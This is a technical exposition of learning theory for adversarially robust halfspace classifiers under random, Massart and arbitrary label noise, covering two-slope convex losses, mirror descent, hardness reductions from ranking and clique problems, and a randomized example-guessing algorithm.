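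Other convex losses have the same weakness. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate a theorem from their earlier work. It covers every loss that is convex, differentiable and nonincreasing, slopes downward at zero and tends to zero for large scores, which includes the logistic loss. For each such loss and each noise rate, there is a distribution on three points, separable with a margin, where the minimizer under noise mislabels half the data. The theorem doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but the hinge loss still fails on the four inputs above.

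Mansour and colleagues argue that the convexity of the loss is not the only cause of the failure. Their boosting algorithm fails on this kind of data when it outputs a linear classifier, but it recovers the right labels at any noise level when it outputs, for example, a decision tree. That doesn't help a learner who needs a halfspace, and the margin formula gives no robustness guarantee for a tree.

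### A convex loss with two slopes

Montasser and colleagues kept the halfspace and changed the loss. Their loss is

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ,

φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ,

where λ = (εγ/2 + η)/(1 + εγ). For η = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this gives λ = 0.205/1.01 ≈ 0.203. The loss falls at a rate of (1 − λ)/γ ≈ 7.97 per unit of score up to γ, and at a rate of λ/γ ≈ 2.03 beyond it. Since λ is below one half, the slope becomes flatter as the score grows, so the loss is convex.

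The loss must keep decreasing after a prediction is correct because flipped labels penalize confidence. Suppose w labels an input correctly with a score z above γ. A fifth of the time the label flips, the score becomes −z, and the loss grows at 7.97 per unit of z. The hinge loss has nothing to offset this growth, so minimizing it favours smaller scores on inputs that w already gets right. Under φ, the other four fifths of the labels reduce the loss at 2.03 per unit. On average, the flipped labels add 0.2 × 7.97 ≈ 1.59 per unit and the correct labels subtract 0.8 × 2.03 ≈ 1.62, so the two effects almost cancel. Montasser and colleagues describe the change as making even a correct prediction incur a loss, but for scores above γ this "loss" is negative, so it slightly rewards confidence.

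At λ = 0, φ is the hinge loss. At λ = 1/2, it is a straight line, proportional to the "unhinged" loss that Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015. Random flips do not change the minimizer of the unhinged loss over weight vectors of bounded length, but that minimizer points along the average of yx. Long and Servedio give a separable distribution on three points where this minimizer mislabels half of the data even without noise. The two-slope loss avoids both failures because its λ matches the noise rate. On the four inputs above, it is minimized at (1, 0) over weight vectors of length at most 1.

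For a general ℓp adversary, the learner uses stochastic mirror descent to minimize the mean of φ over all w with dual norm at most 1. This is a form of gradient descent that takes its steps in a transformed copy of the weights. The transformation is chosen to suit the norm.

1. Draw a fresh example (x, y), and let g be the steepness of φ at the current score: 7.97 or 2.03 in the example.
2. Transform w, add a small multiple of g·y·x, and transform back.
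3. If the dual norm of the result is above 1, project it back onto the set of allowed weights.

For ℓ2 perturbations, the transformation does nothing, and the method is ordinary gradient descent with projection. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the method multiplies each weight by a factor exponential in its component of the step, keeping separate copies for positive and negative weights so that it can represent both signs. The number of rounds grows only with log d, which is about 6.7 for an image with 784 pixels. Ordinary gradient descent could need a number of rounds that grows with d, because an input whose coordinates are all at most 1 in absolute value can have ℓ2 length √d.

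### Why a near-minimizer is robust

The proof compares the mean loss of the learner's halfspace with that of w⋆. Let z be the score of w on an input measured against the true label, before any flip. Averaging φ over the flip gives

mean loss at z = λ + η − 2λη − (λ − η)z/γ + penalty(z).

The penalty is zero when z is above γ, (1 − η)(1 − 2λ)(1 − z/γ) when z is between −γ and γ, and larger still when z is below −γ. With the numbers above, the mean loss is 0.322 − 0.030z, plus a penalty of 0.475(1 − 10z) in the middle range.

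One lemma gives a lower bound on the mean loss of any allowed w. The inputs have ℓp norm at most 1 and w has dual norm at most 1, so z is at most 1 and the part of the loss without the penalty is at least 0.292. Where z is at most γ/2, the penalty is at least 0.238. If p is the fraction of inputs with z ≤ γ/2, the mean loss is therefore at least 0.292 + 0.238p.

The other lemma shows that w⋆ has mean loss at most 2η(1 − λ) ≈ 0.319, because its scores all exceed γ and so incur no penalty. Mirror descent runs until the loss of its output is within λ − η ≈ 0.003 of the minimum. That loss is then at most 0.322, so p ≤ 0.125.

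The last step converts p into a bound on robust error at radius γ/2. On an input with z above γ/2, the halfspace fails only if the label flips, which happens with probability η. The bound counts every other input as a failure. The robust error is therefore at most η + (1 − η)p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, which is η + ε. With the formula for λ, this bound equals η + ε for all values of η, γ and ε.

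Montasser and colleagues put the number of examples at order 1/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²) for ℓ2 perturbations, but this omits the steepness of the loss. Mirror descent needs about (steepness/tolerance)² rounds. Here the steepness is about 1/γ and the tolerance is of order εγ(1 − 2η), so the number of examples should be of order 1/(ε²γ⁴(1 − 2η)²). In the example, this raises the count from 113,000 to about 7 million, up to a constant factor.

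Setting λ = η recovers the published rate. The mean loss is then flat above γ, w⋆ achieves the lowest possible mean loss on every input, and the learner can stop at the much looser tolerance ε(1 − 2η)/2, which is 0.03 in the example and takes about 71,000 rounds. The formula for λ gives the largest value for which the proof works. This is useful when the learner only has an estimate of η, because an estimate slightly above the true rate still works.

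For ℓp perturbations with p below 2, the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with d. The theorem's running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η), so it accounts for this growth.

### The radius in the guarantee

Suppose the inputs have ℓp norm at most 1, some halfspace is robustly correct on all of them at radius γ, and each label flips with probability η. The proof shows that, with high probability, the algorithm outputs a halfspace whose robust error at radius γ/2 is at most η + ε. Montasser and colleagues remark that (1 − c)γ can replace γ/2 for any constant c > 0.

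Guaranteeing robustness at a radius closer to γ takes more rounds. In the proof, the penalty at z = (1 − c)γ is a fraction c of its value at z = 0, compared with one half at z = γ/2. The learner's allowed gap to the minimum is therefore multiplied by 2c, and the number of rounds by 1/(4c²). For example, guaranteeing robustness at 0.9γ instead of γ/2 takes 25 times as many rounds. At the full radius γ the penalty is zero, so the proof gives no guarantee.

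The paper's main theorem omits this loss of radius. It states that halfspaces are robustly learnable under random classification noise for every ℓp perturbation set of radius γ, and the paper's definition of learnable requires robust error at most η + ε at that same radius. The proof derives this from the two-radius theorem, which doesn't imply it. The argument proves only a slightly weaker claim, that if some halfspace withstands perturbations of size γ/(1 − c), the learner can find one whose robust error at radius γ is at most η + ε. Montasser also stated the theorem with a single radius in 2023.

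The linear and cone programs match the best halfspace's radius exactly when the labels are clean, but this method does not. The difference is small for most purposes, because an engineer rarely knows the adversary's radius to within a few per cent.

### Noise that varies with the input

Labelling mistakes usually happen more often on some inputs than on others. Massart noise allows for this by letting the label of each input x flip with its own probability η(x), which the learner does not know and which can be anything from 0 to η. Equivalently, an adversary controls each label with probability η and can either flip it or leave it correct.

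*Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) points out that algorithms designed for random noise can fail under Massart noise, because they are tuned to a fixed flip rate. This can happen even though every input is labelled at least as reliably under Massart noise as under random noise at rate η.

With the two-slope loss, removing label noise from one input can make the learner misclassify another. Suppose the inputs (0.1, 0.99) and (0.1, −0.1) are equally likely and both have true label +, with γ = 0.1 and λ ≈ 0.203 as before. If both labels flip with probability 0.2, the minimizer is (1, 0), which classifies both inputs correctly. If the first input's label never flips but the second's still does, the minimizer moves to about (0.41, 0.91), which gives the second input a score of −0.05 and so misclassifies it. Without flips to offset the gain from a higher score, each extra unit of score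 on the first input lowers its loss by 2.03. Tilting w raises the first score by almost ten times as much as it lowers the second, so the total loss falls even though the second input is misclassified.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that for any convex loss on the score, there is a case where the minimizer does no better than guessing, even though the data have a margin. They also gave the first efficient algorithm for Massart noise on arbitrary data. Before that, no known polynomial-time algorithm reached even 49 per cent error on a simple "or" of input features with only 1 per cent Massart noise.

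The algorithm still minimizes a two-slope loss, with the change of slope at zero instead of at γ. The mean loss of w on an input x is then

(err(w, x) − λ) · |⟨w, x⟩|,

where err(w, x) is the probability that the noisy label differs from w's answer, and λ is slightly above η. The target halfspace w⋆ has err at most η on every input, so its mean loss is negative, and the minimizer's is too. A negative mean requires some inputs with err below λ, and inputs far from the boundary carry the most weight. It follows that for some threshold T, the minimizer has error at most about η + ε among the inputs with |⟨w, x⟩| ≥ T. The algorithm keeps the halfspace for those inputs only, and trains a new one on the rest. It repeats this until few inputs remain.

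In the two-input example, the first round produces a halfspace that classifies the first input correctly and the second incorrectly. The first input lies far from the halfspace's boundary, and the second lies close to it. The algorithm keeps only the halfspace's answer for the first input. The second round trains on the second input alone and classifies it correctly. The total error is 0.1, all from flipped labels.

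The result bounds plain error by η + ε but does not bound robust error. The output is a list of halfspaces with thresholds instead of a single halfspace, so the margin formula does not apply. A small perturbation can move an input across a threshold, so that a different halfspace in the list decides its label.

The bound η + ε is also weaker under Massart noise than under random noise. With random noise at η = 0.2, a classifier with plain error 0.3 disagrees with the true labels on at most about 17 per cent of inputs (0.1/0.6). Under Massart noise, the paper's guarantee is only that the disagreement is at most 2η + ε, which is 50 per cent here. Even if most labels are perfectly reliable, so that the best halfspace has an error far below η, the algorithm's bound stays the same.

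### Why efficient algorithms stop at η

With unlimited computation, a polynomial number of examples is enough to reach plain error OPT + ε, where OPT is the smallest plain error of any halfspace and is at most η. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) showed that, under a widely believed cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error bound that scales with OPT. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites this and two related papers as showing that η + ε is the best guarantee possible for efficient algorithms.

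These results concern plain error, but robust error is never lower than plain error, so a fast robust learner cannot do better on the same data.

Later work improved the algorithm without lowering the error bound. *Classification Under Misspecification* produced a proper learner, whose output is a single halfspace. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, then reduced the number of examples to what the best efficient algorithms need under random noise. Their algorithm, the Perspectron, starts at w = 0 and updates on each example by

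w ← w − step · ((1 − 2η) sgn⟨w, x⟩ − y) · x / (|⟨w, x⟩| + γ).

The bracket has size 2η when w predicts the label correctly and 2(1 − η) when it doesn't, which are the two slopes of φ at λ = η, up to a common factor. The division by |⟨w, x⟩| + γ is new. It offsets the factor |⟨w, x⟩| in the mean loss above, so that a few inputs far from the boundary no longer outweigh many near it. The γ keeps an update from becoming too large when an input is very close to the current boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that whenever the plain error of w is at least η + ε, the average update moves w towards w⋆ by an amount proportional to ε.

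The table compares the guarantees for ℓ2 margins. The counts leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on η.

| Result | Noise | Output | Error bounded by η + ε | Examples | At γ = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues (2020) | random | halfspace | robust, at radius γ/2 | γ⁻⁴ε⁻², or γ⁻²ε⁻² with λ = η | 1,000,000 or 10,000 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) | Massart | list of halfspaces | plain | γ⁻³ε⁻⁵ | 100,000,000 |
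| *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) | Massart | halfspace | plain | γ⁻⁴ε⁻³ | 10,000,000 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) | Massart | halfspace | plain | γ⁻²ε⁻² | 10,000 |

The last row leaves little room for improvement. Any learner needs on the order of γ⁻²ε⁻¹ examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cite a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, which suggests that efficient algorithms need at least γ^(−1/2)ε⁻² examples.

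None of the three Massart algorithms bounds robust error, even though all the inputs are at least γ from the boundary of w⋆. The boundary of the halfspace that the Perspectron returns can pass close to many inputs, and plain error does not measure this. Training on adversarially perturbed inputs doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the direction of each shift depends on the input's noisy label, and the shifted data may no longer satisfy the Massart condition. Montasser and colleagues listed robust learning under Massart noise as an open direction in 2020, and the later results in the table leave it open.

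### Drift and Gaussian data

Two papers from 2026 change the assumptions about the data but still study plain error. In one, Ma and colleagues let the distribution of examples, including the target halfspace, change from one round to the next by at most Δ in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event). Using nearly the same inverse-margin weights as the Perspectron, they reach plain error η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors. With unlimited computation, the excess over the best halfspace would be of order Δ^(1/2)/γ. For Δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.1, these excess terms are 0.1 and 0.01, respectively. They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve the exponent of 1/3, based on a conjecture about algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. This evidence applies even to random classification noise, so Massart noise alone does not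 explain the gap between efficient and optimal learners.

When the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, learners can achieve error below η. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches plain error OPT + ε for halfspaces with any threshold, in time d raised to a power of log(1/ε) when η is a constant below one half. The algorithm also tests the data. If it accepts, the halfspace it outputs has near-optimal plain error even if the data are not Gaussian, and it rarely rejects when the assumptions hold.

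On Gaussian data this result also bounds the robust error. The boundary volume of every halfspace at ℓ2 radius r is below 0.8r, so the robust error at r = 0.1 is at most OPT + ε + 0.08, with no margin assumption. If the data pass the test but are not Gaussian, the formal guarantee covers only plain error. However, one of the test's checks compares the share of the data in thin slabs parallel to the learned boundary with the share expected under a Gaussian, and the slabs nearest the boundary contain the inputs that an adversary can push across it.

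All of these algorithms require the labels that can be wrong to be chosen at random. If an adversary instead chooses a fraction η of the labels to corrupt, then under standard complexity assumptions no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing on arbitrary data.

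## Arbitrarily wrong labels: why the best robust halfspace is NP-hard to find

When labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, finding the halfspace that mislabels the fewest points in a given list is NP-hard, even without perturbations. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which researchers have found no fast algorithm. Robust ERM is therefore NP-hard too. Perturbations add a separate difficulty when the learner must match the best halfspace at exactly the adversary's radius.

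### Examples as constraints on the weights

To prove a learning problem hard, one translates a known hard problem into labelled examples. Each example is a constraint on w. With the convention sgn(0) = +1, ⟨w, x⟩ must be at least 0 if the label is +, and below 0 if the label is −. The learner looks for the w that violates the fewest constraints.

Suppose a chess club wants to rank n players so that the ranking contradicts as few results as possible. For each game in which player j beat player i, create an input x with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, and label it −. The halfspace through the origin with weight vector w classifies this example correctly exactly when wᵢ < wⱼ. Sorting the players by weight gives a ranking, and any ranking can be produced this way by setting each player's weight to their position counted from the bottom. The smallest number of errors is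 therefore the smallest number of contradicted results. If the only results are that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, every ranking contradicts at least one of them, so the best halfspace has error 1/3.

This ranking task is the feedback arc set problem, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) traces the hardness of minimizing a halfspace's errors to Karp's paper. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) cites David Johnson and Franco Preparata's 1978 proof that finding the most accurate halfspace is NP-hard.

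The hardness for a fixed list of examples extends to learners that draw random examples. Let the distribution be uniform over the m examples, and require excess error ε below 1/m. Any halfspace that is not optimal makes at least one extra error, which adds at least 1/m to its error rate, so the learner must return an optimal one. A fast proper learner would therefore solve the ranking problem with high probability, which is impossible unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

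### A radius too small to matter

In a finite sample, every example that a halfspace classifies correctly, ties aside, lies at a positive distance from the boundary. An adversary whose radius is below the smallest of these distances cannot cause new errors.

In the ranking problem, we can give the players evenly spaced weights from −(n−1)/2 to (n−1)/2, in the order of the best ranking. The ℓ2 norm of w is then below √(n³/12). After we divide the inputs by √2 to fit them in the unit ball, every correctly ranked game has an ℓ2 margin of at least √6/n^(3/2), which is about 0.0024 for 100 players. At any smaller radius, the best halfspace's robust error equals its plain error. Since no halfspace has a robust error below its plain error, robust ERM at such a radius also solves the ranking problem. The same argument works under ℓ∞ perturbations for any radius below 4/n².

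These radii shrink only polynomially with the dimension d, so the argument also rules out proper learners whose running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ. Shai Ben-David and Hans Simon proved this in 2000, according to *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019). They also gave an algorithm that competes with the best halfspace at ℓ2 radius γ and runs in polynomial time when γ is constant. The learner's halfspace only has to classify unperturbed inputs well.

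The 2019 paper has a reduction in which the radius doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It starts from the k-clique problem: given a network of n people, decide whether it contains k people who all know each other. The weight vector has one coordinate wᵢ per person and an extra coordinate w⋆ that serves as a unit of measurement. The examples encode the following constraints:

- w⋆ > 0.
- For every pair of strangers i and j, wᵢ + wⱼ ≤ 1.1 w⋆/√k.
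- For every person i, wᵢ ≥ 0.9 w⋆/√k.

Satisfying the last constraint means that person i is in the group. If two strangers both satisfied it, their weights would sum to at least 1.8 w⋆/√k, which violates the constraint on strangers. So as long as w satisfies the first two lines, the people in the group all know each other. The distribution puts almost all its probability on those two lines and only 0.01/n³ on each membership example, so violating a single stranger constraint adds more error than leaving everyone out of the group. The best halfspace therefore satisfies the first two lines and leaves out as few people as possible, so its group is the largest clique.

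If a clique of size k exists, we can set w⋆ = 1/√2 and give each member the weight 1/√(2k) and everyone else 0. Because of the factors 1.1 and 0.9, this halfspace has a margin of 0.1/(2√(2k)) on every example that it classifies correctly. For k = 50 the margin is 0.005, regardless of the size of the network. If there is no such clique, every halfspace has a larger error, even on unperturbed inputs. The reduction therefore applies even to learning without adversarial perturbations, and it limits how the running time of an exact learner can depend on γ.

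### Barely better than guessing

In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora, László Babai, Jacques Stern and Z. Sweedyk showed that it is also NP-hard to find a halfspace with at most ten times as many errors as the best one, and that the same holds for any other constant factor. Their result left open whether a learner could do better than random guessing when the best halfspace makes almost no errors.

Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2006) that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, if some halfspace correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε of a set of labelled points with ±1 coordinates, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on a fraction 1/2 + δ. The result applies to algorithms that must output a halfspace. Before their proof, nobody knew how to efficiently find a halfspace with even 51 per cent accuracy in this situation, and nobody had shown that reaching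 99.9 per cent was hard.

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, let ε and δ shrink as the dimension n grows, under the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms. Daniely reports that they proved no efficient algorithm can distinguish samples on which some halfspace has error at most 2^(−√log n) from samples on which every halfspace has error at least 1/2 − 2^(−√log n). With n = 65,536 and base-2 logarithms, these errors are about 6 and 44 per cent, but the theorem is asymptotic and does not establish hardness at any particular n.

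*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a halfspace that does slightly better than guessing remains NP-hard even when a simpler pattern, an "and" of input features, explains almost all the labels.

These theorems about plain error extend to robust error at a small enough radius. Any halfspace on inputs with ±1 coordinates has an equivalent version with integer weights of size at most about d^(d/2). Its scores are whole numbers, so every nonzero score is at least 1 in absolute value. Any input with a nonzero score is therefore at ℓ∞ distance at least about 1/(d·d^(d/2)) from the boundary, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for d = 20. This radius is far too small to matter in practice, but it can be written with polynomially many digits, which is enough for the reduction.

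At larger radii, weak learning becomes possible. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the Perceptron's plain error is within a factor of about 1/γ of the best robust error at radius γ. If γ = 0.1 and some halfspace has robust error 1 per cent, the Perceptron's plain error is around 10 per cent. Doing better than random guessing therefore can't remain hard at radii much larger than the best halfspace's error. The 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that, unless NP = RP, no proper learner with running time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ can reduce this factor to a constant. (RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms with one-sided error can solve in polynomial time.) Whether a factor of √(1/γ) is achievable in polynomial time was still open at the time.

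### Learners that need not output a halfspace

Every example in the ranking problem is labeled −1, so a classifier that always outputs −1 makes no errors at any radius, but it gives no information about the best ranking. The NP-hardness proofs rely on a good halfspace encoding the solution to a combinatorial problem, and an improper learner can do well without outputting such a halfspace.

*Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* gives a partial answer by extending the theorem to all polynomial threshold functions of constant degree, which are classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. Even if some halfspace is correct on a fraction 1 − ε of the points, it is NP-hard to find a polynomial threshold function of, say, degree 10 that is correct on a fraction 1/2 + ε.

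No one has proved NP-hardness for improper learners in general, and Daniely considers such a proof unlikely without a major breakthrough in complexity theory. The known hardness results instead assume that some other problem is hard, usually one from cryptography or about random instances.

Daniely's own assumption concerns noisy parity constraints. The unknowns are n signs, each +1 or −1. Each constraint requires the product of K of them, some possibly negated, to be +1. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds one quickly. The assumption is that, for some constant η below one half, no efficient algorithm can tell a list of random constraints from a list in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − η. The task gets easier with more constraints. Daniely assumes it is hard with about n^(c√K log K) constraints, for some constant c, while the best known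 algorithms need about n^(K/2).

The reduction to learning works as follows.

1. Turn each constraint into a labelled example. With probability one half, keep the constraint and label it +. Otherwise, negate its first sign and label it −. An assignment that satisfies most of the constraints now predicts most of the labels. If the constraints were random, the labels are fair coin flips that have nothing to do with the inputs.
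2. Expand the inputs so that a halfspace can imitate a parity. A halfspace can't compute a product of K signs directly, so the reduction adds a coordinate for every product of up to about ½√K ln K of the original coordinates. A halfspace on the expanded inputs is then a polynomial threshold function of that degree on the original ones.
3. Run the learner, and check whether its classifier beats guessing on the sample.

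The second step uses the fact that the product of K signs depends only on their sum. For K = 100, a polynomial that always equals the product needs degree 100. But the sum of 100 random signs falls between −22 and 22 about 98 per cent of the time, and a polynomial of degree 22 can take the right value at all 23 possible sums in that range. So if some assignment satisfies most of the constraints, some halfspace on the expanded inputs classifies most of the examples correctly. The reduction first checks that the constraints are spread out enough for the signs to behave like random ones. If they are not, it can already answer "not random". Daniely brings the best halfspace's error below any constant by replacing single constraints with majority votes over several.

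The third step makes the theorem apply to improper learners. A polynomial-time algorithm reads a polynomial number of bits, so it can output at most 2^(polynomial) different classifiers, whatever their form. When the labels are coin flips and the sample is much larger than the number of bits read, the chance that any of these classifiers has accuracy noticeably above one half on the sample is tiny. A classifier that beats guessing is therefore evidence that the constraints were not random.

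Under this assumption, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee error below 1/2 − 1/nᶜ, for any constant c, even if the best halfspace has error 0.1 per cent. Daniely extends the theorem to data with a margin, where the inputs have coordinates ±1 and some halfspace whose absolute weights sum to at most a polynomial in n has a score of at least 1 on almost every example. This halfspace therefore has tiny robust error at an ℓ∞ radius of one over a polynomial in n, so no efficient robust learner can do better than guessing at that radius, whatever kind of classifier it outputs.

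Theorems of this kind depend on unproven assumptions, which may turn out to be false. Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had earlier based similar results on a broader assumption about random constraints. Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted that assumption about a year later. Daniely chose noisy parity partly because researchers had studied it much longer, and several families of algorithms provably fail on it. He also proved the hardness without any assumption for learners that use the data only through estimated averages.

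Tiegel, in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, replaced the random-instance assumption with one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high-dimensional space. It says that no efficient algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice to within a polynomial factor. An efficient learner that beat guessing would solve this problem even for the hardest lattices, whereas a learner that contradicted Daniely's assumption would only have to succeed on typical random constraints. Tiegel concludes, almost as Daniely does, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably better than 50 per cent error, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect. Some of Tiegel's results hold for specific input distributions. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian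 Marginals* (2026) proves hardness for Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, assuming that a related cryptographic problem, Learning With Errors, is hard.

### What an exact radius adds

In the results so far, the difficulty comes from the labels and persists because the adversary's radius is small. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a hardness result caused by the radius itself. The inputs have ℓ∞ norm at most 1, and the adversary's ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, no polynomial-time proper learner gets within any constant factor of the best robust error at that radius. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such a learner's running time must be at least 2 raised to some fixed power of d/ε.

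Their proof starts from a sample of m examples that is hard for plain error and whose best halfspace has no negative weights. The ranking problem has this property too, because adding the same number to every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The proof then appends to each input its own label y as an extra coordinate, and adds slightly more than αm copies of the input (1, …, 1, 0) with the label +, where α is the factor to rule out.

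Scale w so that its absolute weights sum to 1, and let v be the weight on the extra coordinate. A robustly correct example needs a score of at least 0.5 in the direction of its label. The copies of (1, …, 1, 0) are so numerous that a competitive halfspace has to get them right, so the original weights must sum to at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for v. For an original example, the score in the direction of the label is

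y⟨w′, x⟩ + v,

where w′ is the vector of original weights. With v at most 0.5, this can reach 0.5 only if y⟨w′, x⟩ is at least 0, which means that w′ classifies the original example correctly. Conversely, any halfspace with nonnegative weights can be scaled so that its weights sum to 0.5 and combined with v = 0.5, and it then makes the same errors as before. Robust learning on the new sample is therefore as hard as plain learning on the old one.

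Yet the new sample has no wrong labels in the ordinary sense, because the last coordinate determines the label. A halfspace with weight 2/3 on that coordinate and 1/3 spread evenly over the others has margin at least 1/3 on every example, so a linear program can find a perfectly robust halfspace at any radius below 1/3. At radius 0.5, finding even an approximately optimal one is NP-hard.

The example of three chess players who beat each other in a circle shows the same change on a small scale. The table gives the ℓ∞ margins on the modified sample for two weight vectors, each with the extra weight v as its last entry.

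| Weights | Player 2 beat 1 | Player 3 beat 2 | Player 1 beat 3 | Input (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second vector is robust on the whole sample at any radius below 0.5, and finding it requires no knowledge of who beat whom. At exactly 0.5, the adversary can push each of the three games onto the boundary, where the second vector wrongly predicts +1. The first vector then does better, with one error, because it ranks the players. With n players, finding the best weights at radius 0.5 means finding the best ranking. The construction doesn't depend on ties at the boundary, because replacing the extra coordinate y with (1 − 1/n²)y puts the second vector's margin strictly below 0.5 on every game.

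The written proof covers ℓ∞ perturbations, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that it works for any radius γ up to 0.5. For a smaller γ, one can use yγ/(1 − γ) as the extra coordinate. The modified sample then always has a halfspace that is perfectly robust at radius γ/2, so this kind of hardness depends on testing the learner at the same radius as its competitor. If γ is constant and the learner is tested at a radius smaller by a fixed percentage, the same paper gives a polynomial-time proper learner whose robust error is at most 1 + δ times the best, for any constant δ > 0.

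## Accepting a slightly smaller radius: an algorithm exponential in the inverse margin

To get a polynomial-time learner for constant γ, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) made the learner's task easier in two ways. They test its halfspace at a slightly smaller radius than the competitor's, and they let its error exceed the competitor's by a small factor. The learner must output a w with

robust error of w at radius (1 − ν)γ ≤ (1 + δ) · OPT + ε,

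where OPT is the smallest robust error of any halfspace at the full radius γ. The number ν is the radius slack. If ν = δ = 0.1, γ = 0.5, OPT = 4 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, the learner needs robust error at most 5.4 per cent at radius 0.45.

The factor 1 + δ matters as much as the slack. With δ = 0, the clique reduction rules out any proper learner that runs in time f(1/γ) · poly(d, 1/ε), however fast the function f grows. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this in 2019 under the standard assumption that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in a network of n people in f(k) · poly(n) time, for any f.

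### An online learner with few mistakes

The 2020 algorithm uses an online learner as a subroutine, which receives examples one at a time and proposes a halfspace before each one. The learner makes a mistake when its halfspace fails on the next example at radius γ′ = (1 − ν)γ. If some halfspace is robustly correct at radius γ on every example, the learner makes at most M mistakes (its mistake bound), whatever the order and length of the sequence.

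For ℓ2 perturbations, the robust Perceptron is such a learner. Its analysis never needed the examples to be random. Running it at radius γ′ against a competitor with margin γ gives

M ≤ ((1 + γ′)/(γ − γ′))² < 4/(ν²γ²).

For other norms, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a 2001 theorem by Claudio Gentile, which gives a polynomial-time online learner with M of order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²) for ℓp perturbations with 2 ≤ p < ∞, and of order (log d)/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞ perturbations. Both bounds go to infinity as ν goes to zero, so this approach requires accepting a somewhat smaller radius.

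The guarantee says nothing about a sequence with even one wrong label.

### Guessing which examples to trust

Let S be the training sample, and call an example good if the best halfspace w⋆ is robustly correct on it at radius γ. The good examples are unknown, so the algorithm guesses them and runs the online learner on the examples guessed so far.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Run the online learner on the list to get a halfspace w.
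3. Collect the set T of all examples in S on which w fails at radius γ′. If T is empty, output w.
4. Toss a fair coin. On heads, output w and stop.
5. On tails, draw a random example from T, add it to the list and return to step 2. After M + 1 additions, output the current w.

The learner repeats this procedure many times and keeps the halfspace with the fewest failures on S at radius γ′.

In an example run, the sample consists of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6), both with label +, and a second copy of (0.8, 0.2) with the wrong label −. The online learner is the robust Perceptron with γ = 0.8 and γ′ = 0.4. Every halfspace fails on at least one example. The run starts at w = 0, which fails on all three.

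The coin toss leads to a draw with probability 1/2, and the drawn example is good with probability 2/3. Drawing either good example gives a w that is robustly correct on both. If the first is drawn, w becomes (0.8, 0.2), with margins of about 0.82 and 0.92. The algorithm then outputs the new w on the next coin toss with probability 1/2. A single run therefore finds an optimal halfspace with probability at least 1/6, and at least one of 13 runs does so with probability above 90 per cent.

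### The probability that one run succeeds

A run succeeds if it outputs a halfspace whose error on S at radius γ′ is at most (1 + δ) times the smallest possible error on S at radius γ. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1) by considering what can happen in each round.

If the current w is not good enough, T contains more than 1 + δ times as many examples as there are bad examples in the whole sample. Bad examples therefore make up less than a 1/(1 + δ) fraction of T, even if all of them are in T. A random draw from T then gives a good example with probability at least δ/(1 + δ), which is at least δ/2. Because of the coin flip, the draw happens with probability 1/2, so the list gains a good example with probability at least δ/4.

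Suppose instead that the current w is good enough. The coin then outputs it with probability 1/2, which is more than δ/4.

Therefore, with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), the run adds only good examples and never stops at an inadequate halfspace. Each added example is one on which the online learner's current halfspace failed at radius γ′, while w⋆ is robustly correct on all of them. By the mistake bound, the run can add at most M such examples, so it must stop at a halfspace that is good enough.

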